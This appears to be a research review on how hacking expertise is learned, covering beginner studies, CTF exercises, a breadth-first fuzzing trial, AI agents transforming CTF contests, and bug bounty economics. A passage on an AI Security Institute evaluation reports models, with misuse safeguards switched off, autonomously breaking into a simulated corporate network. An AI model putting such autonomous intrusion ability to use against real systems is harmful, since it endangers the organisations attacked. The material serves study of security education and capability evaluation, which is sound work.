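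Even with this help, the beginners solved only 41% of the challenges. Many could not get started, and 30 were stuck until a hint told them what the flaw was. One responded to the hint, "OK, I guess I have something to Google now, so thank you!" Mattei and colleagues call being stuck before the hint "search paralysis". Several people spent more than five minutes trying to think of a query. Others tried one query after another, including a participant who made seven searches in six minutes and said, "There isn't much logic to what I'm doing." In 163 searches, participants looked over the results without opening any, and only 59 of those searches answered the question.

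University courses had not always taught the missing words. One participant had learned in class never to use a certain unsafe function, but not how an attacker could exploit it. This suggests that one reason broad experience helps is that it gives people vocabulary. The name of a flaw is easy to write down and pass on, and someone who knows it can find much more written about the flaw.

Finding the right page was often not enough, though. The beginners visited web pages 711 times, most often while trying to understand how to use the flaw. Two found the same page of step-by-step instructions for a tool. One returned to it nine times and completed the step. The other saw that the page was relevant but could not follow it, because it did not explain how to use the tool in the first place. Collins's laser builders had similar trouble with published articles.

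Many of the remaining difficulties had little to do with security. Computers can store the bytes of a number in either order, and 24 participants forgot to allow for this. One remembered the topic from a course but admitted, "I just didn't really think it was important." About three-quarters of the recorded mistakes came in the last two stages, when people had to work out exactly what input to give the program and then deliver it. The command sheet covered both stages, but many participants dismissed the commands as irrelevant or did not know how to use them.

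The study does not show that spotting a flaw is the easy part, because the interviewer revealed the flaw's name after ten minutes and its location after twenty, leaving participants little time to make mistakes about either. We also cannot tell from the study how much anyone learned, because most people attempted only one program. Previous experience of hacking exercises made no clear difference to performance, but the researchers had turned away anyone with much of it.

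Ten participants were reluctant to read write-ups, the published accounts of how other people solved similar challenges, and one thought it would "ruin the fun". The researchers asked five of the people who were too experienced for the study what they would do if they got stuck, and all five said they would go straight to a write-up. The beginners may have been reluctant because they were following the ideal of the self-taught hacker, or because someone was watching. Twelve participants consulted chatbots, including one who got a working solution but could not explain it.

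Experienced hackers make mistakes too. *Watching over the shoulder of a professional* (2024) examined 30 YouTube screencasts in which security professionals work through CTF-style challenges. Mattei and colleagues, who drew on the study, report that it sorted the mistakes of 11 professionals into four types, including errors of strategy, trouble with tools and programming slips. People who publish screencasts can choose what to show, so these failures are probably not a fair sample. Still, some of the difficulties that beginners take as proof that they are bad at hacking also trouble people who teach it. One beginner concluded, "Wow, I really suck at these," after a solution worked on a local copy of the program but not on the real target.

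### What online exercises teach

Experts often tell beginners to practise on online exercises. In *HackEd*, Votipka, Zhang and Mazurek reviewed 31 popular exercises, selected in October 2019, and worked through 313 challenges. They looked for 30 features that education research, mostly in other subjects, has linked to good teaching. They then discussed their findings with the organisers of 15 exercises.

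Several good practices were common. In 23 exercises, difficulty labels, points or the number of people who had solved each challenge helped players choose ones that suited their experience. In 29, some challenges built on ideas from earlier ones. All but three offered hints or let players ask the organisers questions. In 28, solutions to at least some challenges were available to players.

Thirty exercises taught players how to use a technique, but only six explained when to use it and five explained why. Eighteen did not clearly group challenges that shared an underlying idea, so players had to notice the connections themselves. In 19, the only direct feedback was whether the flag was correct, so a player who was nearly right learned only that the answer was wrong. Only five exercises asked players to write secure code.

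The difficulty labels were not always reliable either. The organiser of Vulnhub, a site where users contribute the challenges, said that a newcomer may find something "really super hard" that an experienced tester saw two weeks ago. Experts forget what they once had to learn, which makes it hard for them to write for beginners. Five exercises also used language that belittled newcomers. One called its first challenge the "idiot" challenge and warned players who failed it that others would make fun of them.

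Votipka and colleagues found that some of the gaps were oversights, as nine organisers had never considered helping players reflect on what they had learned. Other gaps were deliberate. Only nine exercises included programs as complex as real ones, and ten organisers said they avoided realism so players could concentrate on a particular idea. Google's organisers added that exploring a realistic system can depend on luck or take up most of a player's weekend.

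Leaving these chores out makes sense for beginners, since Mattei's participants had so much trouble with tools. *PWN the Learning Curve* describes a collection of about 400 challenges, built up over five years, that goes further by presenting concepts separately before combining them in complete attacks. Some versions also guide players through the technical inspection of the program, so they can practise solving the problem before mastering the tools.

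But simplified exercises also remove most of the search. Players know that the program contains a flaw and that someone designed the exercise to be solvable. Professionals have to decide which program to examine and which parts of it to spend time on, and they may be looking for a flaw that isn't there. Exercises can therefore introduce people to many kinds of flaws without giving them much practice in deciding where to look. HackEd cannot show how serious this problem is, because its reviewers recorded only whether each exercise used a given teaching practice, not how well it did so or what players learned.

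Cole (2022), in *Impact of Capture The Flag (CTF)-style vs. Traditional Exercises*, compared the two types of assignment in an introductory university class on computer security. Traditional assignments gave students step-by-step instructions and had them record their progress. CTF-style assignments let students find their own route to the solution and ended with a token of success, like a flag. Students reported significantly higher motivation for the CTF-style work, but their scores on the exam questions relevant to each type of assignment did not differ significantly.

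Cole concludes that the students gained motivation without learning any less. That is a little too strong, because a comparison in a single class can easily miss a small difference. Exam questions for beginners are also a poor test of whether someone can find a flaw that nobody has pointed out. But motivation may matter more here than in a subject that people can finish in a term. If experts' advantage comes from years of meeting different flaws, much of it in their free time, then whatever keeps people practising could have effects that an end-of-term exam would not measure.

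In *Effectiveness of CTF education*, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre tested participants' knowledge and skills at two capture-the-flag (CTF) events. It concluded that a written exam and a contest of separate puzzles differ mainly in the phrasing of their questions. Both mark answers as right or wrong, and both assume an answer exists.

### A written procedure on trial

The most direct attempt to write this skill down came from the US military. In *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, Nosco, Marrero and colleagues (2020) tried to turn intricate individual work into an assembly line. They thought hackers wasted effort by picking one program and digging into it without any sign that they would find flaws. So they added a step for choosing targets to the start of the process Votipka had described, and wrote rules for who should do what.

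Their procedure relies on fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of generated inputs to another program and record the ones that make it crash. A fuzzer often needs a harness, code that delivers the inputs to the right part of the target program. Writing the harness takes human effort, but the fuzzer can then run by itself.

Nosco and colleagues divide hackers into three levels. Apprentices can run existing tools, journeymen can also modify a program so that the tools work on it, and masters can build new tools. Apprentices take targets from a long queue and try the simplest thing that might work on each. When they get stuck, they write down what they have learned, pass the target to the journeymen and take another. Masters handle targets that are exceptionally important or that everyone else got stuck on, starting from the others' notes. Once a fuzzer is running on a target, everyone leaves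 it alone until the results are in.

Nosco and colleagues contrast a breadth-first strategy, in which hackers move between targets, with the depth-first habit of staying with one. The breadth-first strategy resembles the apprenticeships that Lave and Wenger described, because newcomers do small jobs that the team needs. But unlike a tailor's apprentice, who sees the finished garment, an apprentice hacker may hand over a half-examined program and learn the outcome only from someone else's notes.

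To help leaders decide which targets to pursue, the procedure includes a formula:

P = (L × V) − (T × S)

P is the expected profit from working on a target, L is the likelihood of success, V is its value, T is the time the work will take, and S is the level of skill it requires. The formula does not give units or a way to estimate the likelihood of finding a flaw in a program that nobody has examined. A leader could use it as a reminder of what to consider, but would still need experience to estimate the numbers.

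In November 2019 the researchers tried both strategies on 12 volunteers from US Cyber Command, in two teams of six with similar amounts of experience. Most of the 15 applicants were close to beginners, and eight had been hacking for less than a year. After a day of training, one team worked depth-first for four days while the other worked breadth-first, and then they swapped.

All the targets came from a four-year-old version of OpenWrt, open-source software for devices such as routers. Depth-first teams had two programs to attack, both of which accepted network connections by default, while breadth-first teams could choose from about 1,000. Afterwards the researchers ran each harness for 24 hours, three times, and counted the distinct bugs.

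| Team | Strategy | Harnesses written | Bugs found in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first week | Depth-first | 8 | 3, 2, 3 |
| A, second week | Breadth-first | 42 | 31, 23, 40 |
| B, first week | Breadth-first | 61 | 42, 49, 40 |
| B, second week | Depth-first | 12 | 4, 4, 4 |

Both teams found more than ten times as many bugs working breadth-first as they did working depth-first. Practice alone does not explain this, since team B worked breadth-first first and found fewer bugs the following week. The teams found a serious kind of memory error only when working breadth-first.

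The statistical evidence is weaker than the counts suggest. The researchers wanted a p-value (the chance of seeing so large a difference if the strategies were equally good) below 0.020. They compared the strategies within each team and between the teams in the first week, and got values between 0.032 and 0.038. The value fell to 0.002 only when they pooled the results. The test gives that figure if every run in the table counts as a separate observation. But repeated runs of the same harness show how much fuzzing results vary by chance, not how much one team of hackers differs from another, and there were only two teams. The comparisons that missed the threshold also mean little, because with only three results on each side, no difference could be large enough to pass it.

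The difference in the number of targets is harder to dismiss. Nosco and colleagues expected readers to object that a thousand programs contain more bugs than two. They agree, and reply that this is why hackers should not commit to one program. That is a fair answer for an organisation that can benefit from a flaw in any of a thousand programs. A company that has to secure one product has less choice, though it can divide a large program such as a browser into many smaller targets. Depth-first work can also succeed with enough time and skill. Google's Project Zero team spent a year on the libraries underneath Apple's Safari browser and found 26 bugs.

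Another weakness is that the researchers led the teams themselves and favoured the breadth-first strategy, although they tried not to let this influence their guidance. They also counted crashes that software had sorted into distinct bugs, without scoring the bugs for importance. A single flaw in a program open to the network could matter more than dozens in programs that hardly anyone uses.

The trial also lacked a comparison with experienced hackers working in their own way, which limits it as a test of codification. Both strategies came with written steps and a shared board for tracking progress, so the result favours one set of instructions over another. It is still good evidence that instructions can make beginners useful quickly. When the teams worked depth-first, novices found helpful information on the web early on but then contributed much less, because the remaining tasks were too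 hard. The breadth-first queue always held something they could do, and all the volunteers thought this strategy made it easier for novices to contribute.

It is less clear whether the volunteers became better hackers. The researchers tested them three times, giving them an hour each time to work on five new programs, and found no significant change in their scores. The p-value for all 12 people was 0.02024, which just missed the threshold for significance, so a larger trial might have detected an improvement. The volunteers felt better prepared afterwards.

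They also felt less like part of a team when they worked breadth-first, because they communicated mainly through notes. This could be a serious drawback if people learn the skill mostly from one another. Nosco and colleagues had a practical reason to accept it. When they paired novices with experts, the experts often spent more time teaching than hacking.

The rules the researchers managed to write down mostly cover how the work is organised: where targets come from, what to try first, when to give up and what to hand over. Even the handover was difficult. In a pilot study, the hackers' written instructions varied in quality, and other people sometimes lost hours because they could not get a harness to run from them. The team then required every hacker to supply a Dockerfile, a script that rebuilds the necessary setup on another computer. A script that lacks an essential step will usually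 fail when someone runs it, which exposes omissions that could go unnoticed in a written description.

Much of the rest still depended on experience. Leaders had to judge how likely a target was to contain a valuable flaw, and journeymen had to adapt programs that the standard tools could not handle. The procedure specified when to call in a master, but not how the master should solve the problem. People also had to work out which crashes an attacker could use, and the breadth-first strategy gave them many more crashes to examine. One program produced thousands. Nosco and colleagues were still looking for a way to sort through all the crashes while the teams kept adding targets.

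## Hacking competitions as training and as evidence of skill

Like Votipka's team, employers and governments have looked for skilled hackers among top-ranked CTF teams, assuming that only people good at finding flaws could rank highly. AI agents have made that assumption unreliable and may also have made contests a worse way to learn.

### How a contest taught

CTFs began at the DEF CON conference in the mid-1990s, according to *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026). In attack-defence contests, teams try to break into one another's network services while protecting their own. The more common format is Jeopardy, in which teams choose from a board of separate puzzles and earn more points for harder ones. Beginners can start with the easy puzzles and work up to the harder ones.

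Many puzzles come from real work. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, describe how a researcher who has found a flaw in a product may build a small version of it for others to exploit. Players who get stuck can ask in a chat channel, message the puzzle's designer or wait for the write-ups that teams publish after the event. One of the Warwick researchers, who has played since 2014, says that someone who solves a puzzle by hand learns a class of flaw that turns up in other products. Contests were therefore a good source of the broad experience that Votipka's hackers had and his testers mostly lacked. Write-ups and teammates could also explain when to use a technique, which most of the exercises in the HackEd review did not.

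Players could use the public scoreboard to see whether they were improving, and strong teams could use it to find recruits. In the essay *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), a former top competitor describes entering a 48-hour solo contest in 2021, the year they started university, and winning it in two hours. They went on to win Australia's largest contest several times with the team Blitzkrieg, then joined TheHackersCrew, an international team that regularly placed in the top ten. Few people win their first contest, so most players must have advanced much more slowly, but they could follow the same route.

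### AI agents enter the contests

CTF players have always used software to save time, such as programs that try known attacks on a weak cipher. The player still had to recognise the flaw and choose the program. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, players could paste in an easy cryptography puzzle and sometimes get back a script that produced the flag. Models took longer to solve puzzles that required taking apart compiled programs, because early models could not read the programs or operate the tools for inspecting them.

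Agents removed much of that protection. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run a command, read the result and try again. Hack The Box, a company that runs contests and sells hacking practice, describes a 2025 contest between eight AI teams and 403 human teams in *AI vs Human*. Five of the AI teams solved 19 of the 20 puzzles. Models also became able to take in much more text at once, enough for a whole puzzle and a long record of attempts to solve it. Players told Macaulay and colleagues that performance jumped in January and February 2026.

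Some organisers did not notice how quickly this was happening. Before a university contest for beginners, the Warwick researchers asked about its AI policy. The organisers replied that they didn't need one because language models were not much help. The researchers later tested their own agent on the contest. It downloaded every puzzle, started a separate solver for each and solved 20 of them in under ten minutes.

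Harder contests were affected too. In the 2026 qualifying round of DiceCTF, models solved almost every puzzle in a category that players regard as one of the hardest anywhere. At Insomni'hack, the top team solved 27 of 30 challenges using AI. Of the three that AI did not solve, one involved about eight gigabytes of data, which the tools could not take in, another was a video game on a physical console, and the third required players to manipulate the organisers in person. AI failed on at least two of these because an agent could not physically take part, so the failures are weak evidence of how much security knowledge the challenges required.

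### Why falling solve times do not settle the matter

*The Death of the CTF* (2026) looks for AI's effect over a longer period. Hack The Box regularly releases practice machines, which are computers with planted flaws, and players race to break in first. The paper uses the fastest times to get a foothold and to gain full control on each of 423 machines released between March 2017 and October 2025. Over the whole period, the fastest time to full control fell by about 16% a year. The paper also compares machines released before and after ChatGPT came out.

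| Difficulty | Machines before / after | Median minutes to full control, before | Median minutes, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81 / 43 | 54.8 | 28.9 | −47% |
| Medium | 96 / 47 | 106.0 | 72.5 | −32% |
| Hard | 66 / 32 | 261.1 | 191.1 | −27% |
| Insane | 43 / 15 | 926.6 | 302.5 | −67% |

The fall has at least three other possible explanations. The site may have gained players, and the best time tends to be faster in a large group than in a small one, even if nobody has improved. Players also had more write-ups to learn from and better tools unrelated to AI.

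The paper argues that these factors cannot explain the whole pattern. A larger crowd, it argues, should speed up every level about equally, whereas times fell more on harder machines. The medians don't really show this, because Easy machines sped up more than Medium or Hard ones, and the large fall for Insane machines depends on only 15 recent releases. The paper also argues that write-ups should mainly help players get a foothold, whereas the later stage of the attack sped up more. The later stage did speed up more at three levels, but on Easy machines the foothold times fell further.

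According to the paper, tools explain the gradual decline before ChatGPT but not the sharper fall afterwards. However, a steady decline of 16% a year would roughly halve the times over the about four years between the midpoints of the two periods, and three of the four medians fell by less than half. The table could therefore look much the same if nothing unusual had happened in 2022. AI may still have caused part of the decline, since the 16% figure includes the years after ChatGPT.

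*The Death of the CTF* acknowledges that solve times cannot show how anyone solved a machine, and it proposes that platforms record when players use AI. Its data end before the jump that players reported in early 2026. The contests where teams openly used agents are better evidence that AI has changed contest results, but they cannot show how much of the long decline it caused.

### What a contest is for

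For the Warwick study, researchers reviewed published tests of models on CTF puzzles, observed contests during the 2025–26 season, read public forums where players argue about AI, and interviewed three experienced players and organisers. They also drew on their own experience of playing. Three interviews can illustrate the range of opinion but cannot show how common each view is, and one interviewee had seen an outline of the study's argument beforehand.

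According to this argument, people disagree about whether AI is a tool or a form of cheating because they have not agreed on what a contest is for. An agent is as legitimate as a fast computer if the aim is to find the fastest route to a flag, but a flag it finds is worthless as evidence if the aim is to develop or certify human skill. When organisers do not choose between these aims, players do whatever scores the most points.

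The interviewees, who appear under pseudonyms, fit this account fairly well. Elmer, who plays cryptography puzzles at national-team level, is happy to use AI to look things up but thinks agents ruin contests. Hani, who designs challenges, compared banning AI to banning calculators, though he worried that younger players were skipping the dull hours that build understanding. Jammy had meant to learn cryptography but never did, because he found that a model could do it all. He said that if a contest rewards only the answer, players will take the shortest way to it.

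Declaring a purpose helps explain the quarrel but doesn't end it, because organisers still have to enforce their rules. They can do this reasonably well when everyone is in one room. For one national final, the UK Cyber Team gave players locked-down laptops that blocked even copying and pasting. One player still reached an AI feature through a search tool, and the organisers caught the player by inspecting network traffic.

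Online contests have fewer ways to check how players use AI. RitzSec allowed limited AI use and banned about a hundred teams after the event for exceeding the limits. The organisers required write-ups from teams in line for prizes, interviewed the top teams about the hardest puzzles, and looked for flags that a model had invented. They treated suspiciously fast solves only as a reason to investigate. The 2026 qualifiers for the DEF CON contest let players use AI, but not to solve a puzzle outright, and asked them to describe their play as no-AI, low-AI or human-led. Players who lie about their AI use can gain a lot at little risk.

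Other organisers have separated players who use AI from those who don't. KalmarCTF gave people who said they were not using AI a separate scoreboard, but no prizes. Macaulay and colleagues think few people will enter such a division unless it offers a reward. Hackfest also had separate scoreboards at *HFCTF 2026*, a 24-hour contest in Quebec City on October 29 and 30. But twice as many players signed up for its No-AI scoreboard as for its AI one, according to the team lead, dax (2026), in *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed*. Players without agents no longer felt they had to use them to keep up.

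HFCTF took place on site, which probably helped. Attendance also fell to fewer than 250, and sign-ups cannot show what people who had already given up on contests would have preferred. The volunteers had to act as "AI police", and some disliked questioning teams they suspected. Both scoreboards used the same puzzles, because writing two sets would have doubled the work. The organisers also tried new kinds of scoring, partly in response to agents, but most players preferred the ordinary format. The organisers plan to divide the scoreboard in a similar way next year.

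### The broken ladder

The gloomiest account, *The CTF scene is dead* (May 2026), argued that AI had broken the ladder from beginner to expert. Beginners used to see their progress as they solved more puzzles, placed higher and joined better teams. Now teams with agents fill the top of the board, so a beginner who works by hand sees little progress and has a reason to use agents before developing the instincts that the agents replace. Designers also have less reason to spend weeks on a puzzle that an agent will solve in minutes. According to the piece, several strong teams have stopped playing or send far fewer people, and some of the best contests no longer run.

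The writer did well under the old system and misses it, and so may overstate the loss. But Elmer, who still competes, described the same discouragement. He used to feel he had a fighting chance, and now finds that dozens of teams have already solved everything. Meanwhile, contests designed around AI have grown. The competitions that Xi and colleagues ran had 17 teams in 2023 and 95 in 2025, although only about half of the teams registered for the main 2025 event took part.

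People can still practise in training labs. The essay recommends Hack The Box and picoGym, where users expect to learn and have less reason to cheat. Labs still offer the puzzles and many of the explanations, but they are less useful for getting noticed by a stronger team. The competition ladder led players to experienced people who were willing to help, as well as to harder puzzles, and Fulton's interviews suggest that finding such people makes a big difference.

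### Whether AI helps newcomers learn

Another reply is that AI lets people take part who would once have given up. Macaulay and colleagues describe a fairly new player at a 2026 contest who ran into an unfamiliar restriction on a program's input. An AI assistant identified the kind of problem and suggested an approach, but did not produce the flag. This plausibly helped, since most of Mattei's beginners could not get started without the name of the flaw, which a chatbot can often supply.

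*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one novice for almost a year. The novice, one of the two researchers, was a computer science student who had never entered a CTF. She used an AI agent system to attempt five puzzles from Austria's national contest. The researchers surveyed 29 practitioners and compared her results with those of respondents who had tried the same puzzles the year before.

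She solved four of the five puzzles. She was faster than the average respondent on two and slightly slower on another, which took her an hour. But a puzzle labelled as suitable for beginners took her seven hours, compared with an average of under two, partly because the AI could not use a debugging tool properly and she had to do some of the work herself. She spent ten hours and 20 attempts on the puzzle she failed to solve. She tried more approaches than the average respondent on all five. Afterwards she felt she could learn to hack, and said she could do beginner puzzles without help.

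Nobody tested whether she could. She had about six years' experience of working with computer systems, so she was new to hacking but not to the tools and concepts that had been too hard for many of Mattei's beginners. The study had no similar student working without AI, so any progress might have come from a year of practice rather than from the AI. The comparison group was tiny for some puzzles, with only four people for each of the two hardest, and its members reported their own times. The study used models from 2024 and early 2025. Today's agents would probably solve more of the puzzles and leave a novice with less to do, so better results would not necessarily mean that the novice had learned more.

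Xi and colleagues could see more of how people used AI because teams in their contests had to submit their conversations with models or the records of their agents. In the main 2025 event, 17 teams worked by conversing with a model and solved an average of 2.7 of the 16 puzzles. Two teams that left the work to autonomous agents averaged 5.5, and three that combined the methods averaged 7.7. We can't conclude from these averages which method is better, because so few teams used agents and the more experienced teams may well have been the ones that chose to build them.

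The conversations are more informative about learning. The researchers used a language model to classify 48 of them. It labelled 29 as AI-dependent, meaning that the AI led the problem-solving, and these averaged fewer than two rounds. It labelled another seven as collaborative, meaning that the player helped plan and check the work, and these averaged about ten rounds. Two human reviewers checked 15 of the labels and agreed with 12.

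Many players seem to have asked for an answer and taken it. But the contest required them to get their flags with a model's help, so it does not show what they would have done if given a choice. A player might also study an answer afterward. The researchers did not measure learning, but they plan to test participants before and after future contests.

Results from NeuroGrid, a larger contest that Hack The Box ran in November 2025, are also hard to interpret. It had 120 teams with AI agents and 958 without. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (SecurityBrief, 2026) reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives figures that seem to conflict with this. AI teams solved puzzles at 3.2 times the rate of human teams across the whole field, but at only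 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. The two reports use different measures, and the teams with agents may already have differed in skill from those without.

The evidence supports a limited version of the reply about newcomers. AI can get them past an early obstacle and produce flags they might not have found alone, but nobody has shown that they come away more skilled. At a contest for younger players, the organisers supplied a model that could explain concepts but not solve challenges. Elmer saw many teams try to make it solve them anyway, fail, and lose interest.

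### The hardest problems

Defenders of CTFs also point to elite finals, where AI still cannot solve some problems. *The CTF scene is dead* acknowledged this in May but argued that it was irrelevant, because very few people reach those finals, and they get there through easier qualifying rounds. If agents take over the qualifiers, fewer skilled people will reach the problems that agents cannot solve.

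Even the hardest problems are no longer safely beyond AI models. Macaulay and colleagues wrote that the ceiling in cryptography was "untouched" because models recombine patterns from their training and cannot produce genuinely new mathematical reasoning, but they also warned that the boundary was moving. Pogorelec reports that the best human team at NeuroGrid still solved more problems than the best AI team. By the following autumn, models had advanced a long way.

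On December 1, 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, in every completed run and without human help. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. No model had completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

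The test differed from an attack on a real company. The institute switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. But the designers had not planted a route in, so the models could not have been retracing an intended solution, as players do in a contest. The result is strong evidence against the idea that models can break only what someone has already explained how to break, though it doesn't show that they can also solve the cryptography puzzles the Warwick researchers had in mind.

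Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that September in which models looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the Hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any at the top level, Elite. Contest designers could write challenges at that level, but very few human players would be able to solve them, and the designers might have to replace them within months.

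### Hiring and training AI red teamers

None of these studies followed CTF players into jobs testing AI systems, so any claim about what the loss of a trusted scoreboard means for AI red teaming is an inference. The simplest inference is that employers should ask when and how a candidate earned a ranking. A result from before agents became common, or from a supervised final, is still reasonable evidence of unaided skill. A high place in an open online contest in 2026 might reflect skill, a good agent or a large budget. Macaulay and colleagues report that one team spent about $8,000 on AI during a single contest.

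Employers could copy RitzSec and ask candidates to explain how they solved a challenge. This would catch people who had pasted in an agent's answer without reading it. It might also reward fluent candidates who had studied the answer afterwards, and count against skilled ones who can't fully explain what they do. Watching someone work on an unfamiliar system for a few hours would probably be more informative, although it would cost more.

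It is also unclear how much unaided skill employers need, because AI red teamers can use agents at work, as strong CTF teams already do in contests. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that agents made up only 2.7% of accounts in one contest but appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams, though the company says this does not prove that agents caused the success. Its chief executive, Haris Pylarinos, argued in a briefing on NeuroGrid that the benefits depend on how well people direct agents and check their work. Hack The Box sells training, so it has an interest in saying so. If Pylarinos is right, a contest that allows AI could be a good test for some of these jobs, provided its organisers say they are testing how well people direct and check agents.

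Checking an agent's output may be harder in AI red teaming than in a CTF, because a CTF scoreboard rejects a false flag immediately, while judgements about harm often have no such check. A tester who has always relied on agents may also have had little practice in doubting them. One newer player in the Warwick study asked an assistant to reconstruct a ship's route, got a confident, detailed answer that was wrong, and discovered the error only by calculating the distances by hand from the raw data.

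On the other hand, AI red teaming may lose less than penetration testing does. CTF rankings measured how well people broke software, and a high rank never showed that someone could recognise harmful advice or judge how serious it was. Contests to break AI models are closer to the work AI red teamers do. If employers rely less on CTF rankings, they might consider more people from other backgrounds, though they could just as easily replace the rankings with another security credential.

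The training problem is developing more slowly, but Hani already sees a widening gap between senior players who learned before language models and juniors who depend on them. If fewer people learn by hand in their free time, companies that want testers who can work without an agent, or tell when one is wrong, may have to train them. Contests used to provide much of this training for free, and Nosco's team found that it takes a lot of experts' time.

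## Bug bounty records and interviews with bounty hunters

Bug bounties also let hackers practise, but on real products, where nobody has planted a flaw and there may be none to find. The programmes record which reports they accept, and researchers have interviewed both the hunters and the people who handle their reports.

A company that runs a bounty first publishes its scope, meaning the systems and kinds of failure it will accept reports about, and usually a table of rewards by severity. A hunter who finds something in scope writes a report explaining how to reproduce it. Someone then triages the report, sorting it as valid, invalid, duplicate or urgent. If two hunters report the same flaw, normally only the first gets paid. The company fixes the flaw and negotiates with the hunter over when to make it public. Netscape, which made an early web browser, pioneered the idea in 1995. Platforms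 such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd now organise most bounty work. They put hackers in touch with companies, handle the payments and triage reports for an extra fee.

Triage can be hard even when both sides agree on the facts. In March 2022 a hunter reported a flaw in curl, a free program that transfers data over networks and runs in phones, cars, televisions and many other devices. A malicious server could send curl into an endless loop by closing a connection in the middle of a message. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, agreed that this was a bug but decided that it was not a vulnerability. Any server can already keep a transfer waiting forever by sending nothing, so the loop seriously affected only applications that allowed endless transfers anyway. The hunter disagreed. Hunters can therefore see quickly and clearly what a program does, but they wait longer for people to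 decide whether a finding counts, and those decisions are more open to dispute.

### Paid by the piece

Ellis and Stevens, in *Bounty Everything* (2022), describe bug bounty work as piecework. Companies pay for each bug, on terms that vary greatly between companies, and hunters get neither the job security nor the access that a company's own security staff have. The report draws on more than 40 interviews with bounty workers and security experts, according to the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies, which hosted its launch. Ellis and Stevens also warn that badly designed programmes can sustain a business model in which companies release unfinished software and rely on workers with little job security to find the faults.

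Advertised rewards give a misleading idea of what hunters earn. Apple's top reward was $1 million in early 2022, but most bounties were closer to $200 than $2,000, according to Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs*. In 2016 the US Defense Department opened its first bounty, Hack the Pentagon, to more than 1,400 hackers. The programme produced 138 reports and cost $75,000, or about $540 a report. Even if each report came from a different hacker, about nine in ten earned nothing, though some may never have started looking.

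*Bug Hunters’ Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey that found a similar spread. Of the 115 hunters who gave their yearly bounty income, 90 earned less than $30,000 and 12 earned at least $75,000. Most respondents hunted for under 20 hours a week, so a low bounty income doesn't necessarily mean a low overall income, and many hunters live in countries where a dollar buys more. The insecurity of bounty income matters most to people who depend on it.

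Piecework also affects which searches people can afford. An employer pays a tester for a month spent studying a program even if the tester finds nothing, and may be glad to learn that the program held up, but a bounty hunter earns nothing for that month. Someone who lived on bounties could hardly afford the fruitless summer that one of Votipka's hackers spent on a single program. Bounty records also leave out such searches, so they can't show how much effort a typical finding takes.

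### What hunters value

Akgul and colleagues started by asking 56 hunters to list everything that influenced them. They condensed the answers into 54 factors, asked 159 hunters to rate each one, and interviewed 24. Ratings such as "very important" are not evenly spaced like centimetres, so the researchers did not average them. They looked only at which of two factors a person rated higher, and used these comparisons to calculate a worth, *w*, for each factor. Worths have a simple interpretation:

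P(a hunter prefers A to B) = *w*<sub>A</sub> / (*w*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>)

Among the benefits of hunting, money had a worth score of 0.191, learning 0.170, enjoyment 0.140 and reputation 0.048. From these scores, the model predicts that a hunter would choose money over learning only 53% of the time, but over reputation 80% of the time.

The low value respondents placed on reputation is surprising, given how hard hackers worked for it in the 1990s. It is also surprising because the researchers found most of them by writing to people with both a public bug report and a Twitter account, who might be expected to care about being known. Respondents may have been reluctant to admit that they cared. The sample also leaves out people who tried bounties but could not get started, some of whom may have cared more about money than the hunters who stayed.

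Hunters learned mainly from one another's published reports, which 18 of the 24 interviewees mentioned. One said the reports were useful because "It's all about the thought process." Respondents rated access to these reports as far more useful than platforms' free teaching materials. This agrees with what the hackers in Votipka's study said about courses, and suggests that a worked example teaches more of the skill than general instructions do. Hunters can also copy a report too literally. One described everyone taking the attack from a new report and trying it on other companies' programmes.

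Hunters care most about scope when choosing a programme. Fifteen interviewees preferred a wide one, usually because more systems should contain more flaws. A narrow scope can also make the test unrealistic. One hunter wanted to know whether an adversary could reach customers' data, and pointed out that adversaries "don't have scopes". Of the 16 challenges, the worst were slow or missing replies and disputes over how serious a flaw was. Both deprive hunters of feedback as well as money. Duplicate reports ranked only fifth, although the rule about them strongly affects which flaws are worth looking for.

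### What paying the first finder teaches

A simple calculation shows how the duplicate rule works. A hunter's expected pay from a search is:

reward × chance that the report is valid × chance that nobody reported the flaw first

All the figures in this table are invented.

| Target | Reward | Chance valid | Chance duplicate | Hours | Expected pay | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common flaw, some rivals | $1,000 | 20% | 50% | 10 | $100 | $10.00 |
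| Common flaw, many rivals | $1,000 | 20% | 90% | 10 | $20 | $2.00 |
| Flaw in business rules | $3,000 | 10% | 10% | 20 | $270 | $13.50 |

A flaw in business rules might let a customer claim the same refund twice. The code does what the programmer intended, but nobody thought through the policy. A hunter has to understand how the shop works to find such a flaw, so fewer people look for them.

The business flaw pays slightly better per hour even when few hunters compete for the common flaw. But it pays less often, about once in 220 hours compared with once in 100, so a hunter who needs money soon might reasonably stay with the common flaw. When duplicates reach 90%, the common flaw pays only once in 500 hours, and anyone with the skill to find other flaws will switch to them. Beginners often lack that skill, so they keep competing for the flaws that everyone else can find.

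The rule helps people learn because it rewards them for looking where others have not, which is a large part of adversarial expertise. Some of Akgul's interviewees had clearly made this kind of estimate. One sought out programmes that didn't pay, because they still had easy flaws to find. Another preferred modest rewards from a company whose systems they knew well, since they would find more flaws there. But most liked to work on familiar technology, so the rule can make people better specialists instead of broadening their skills.

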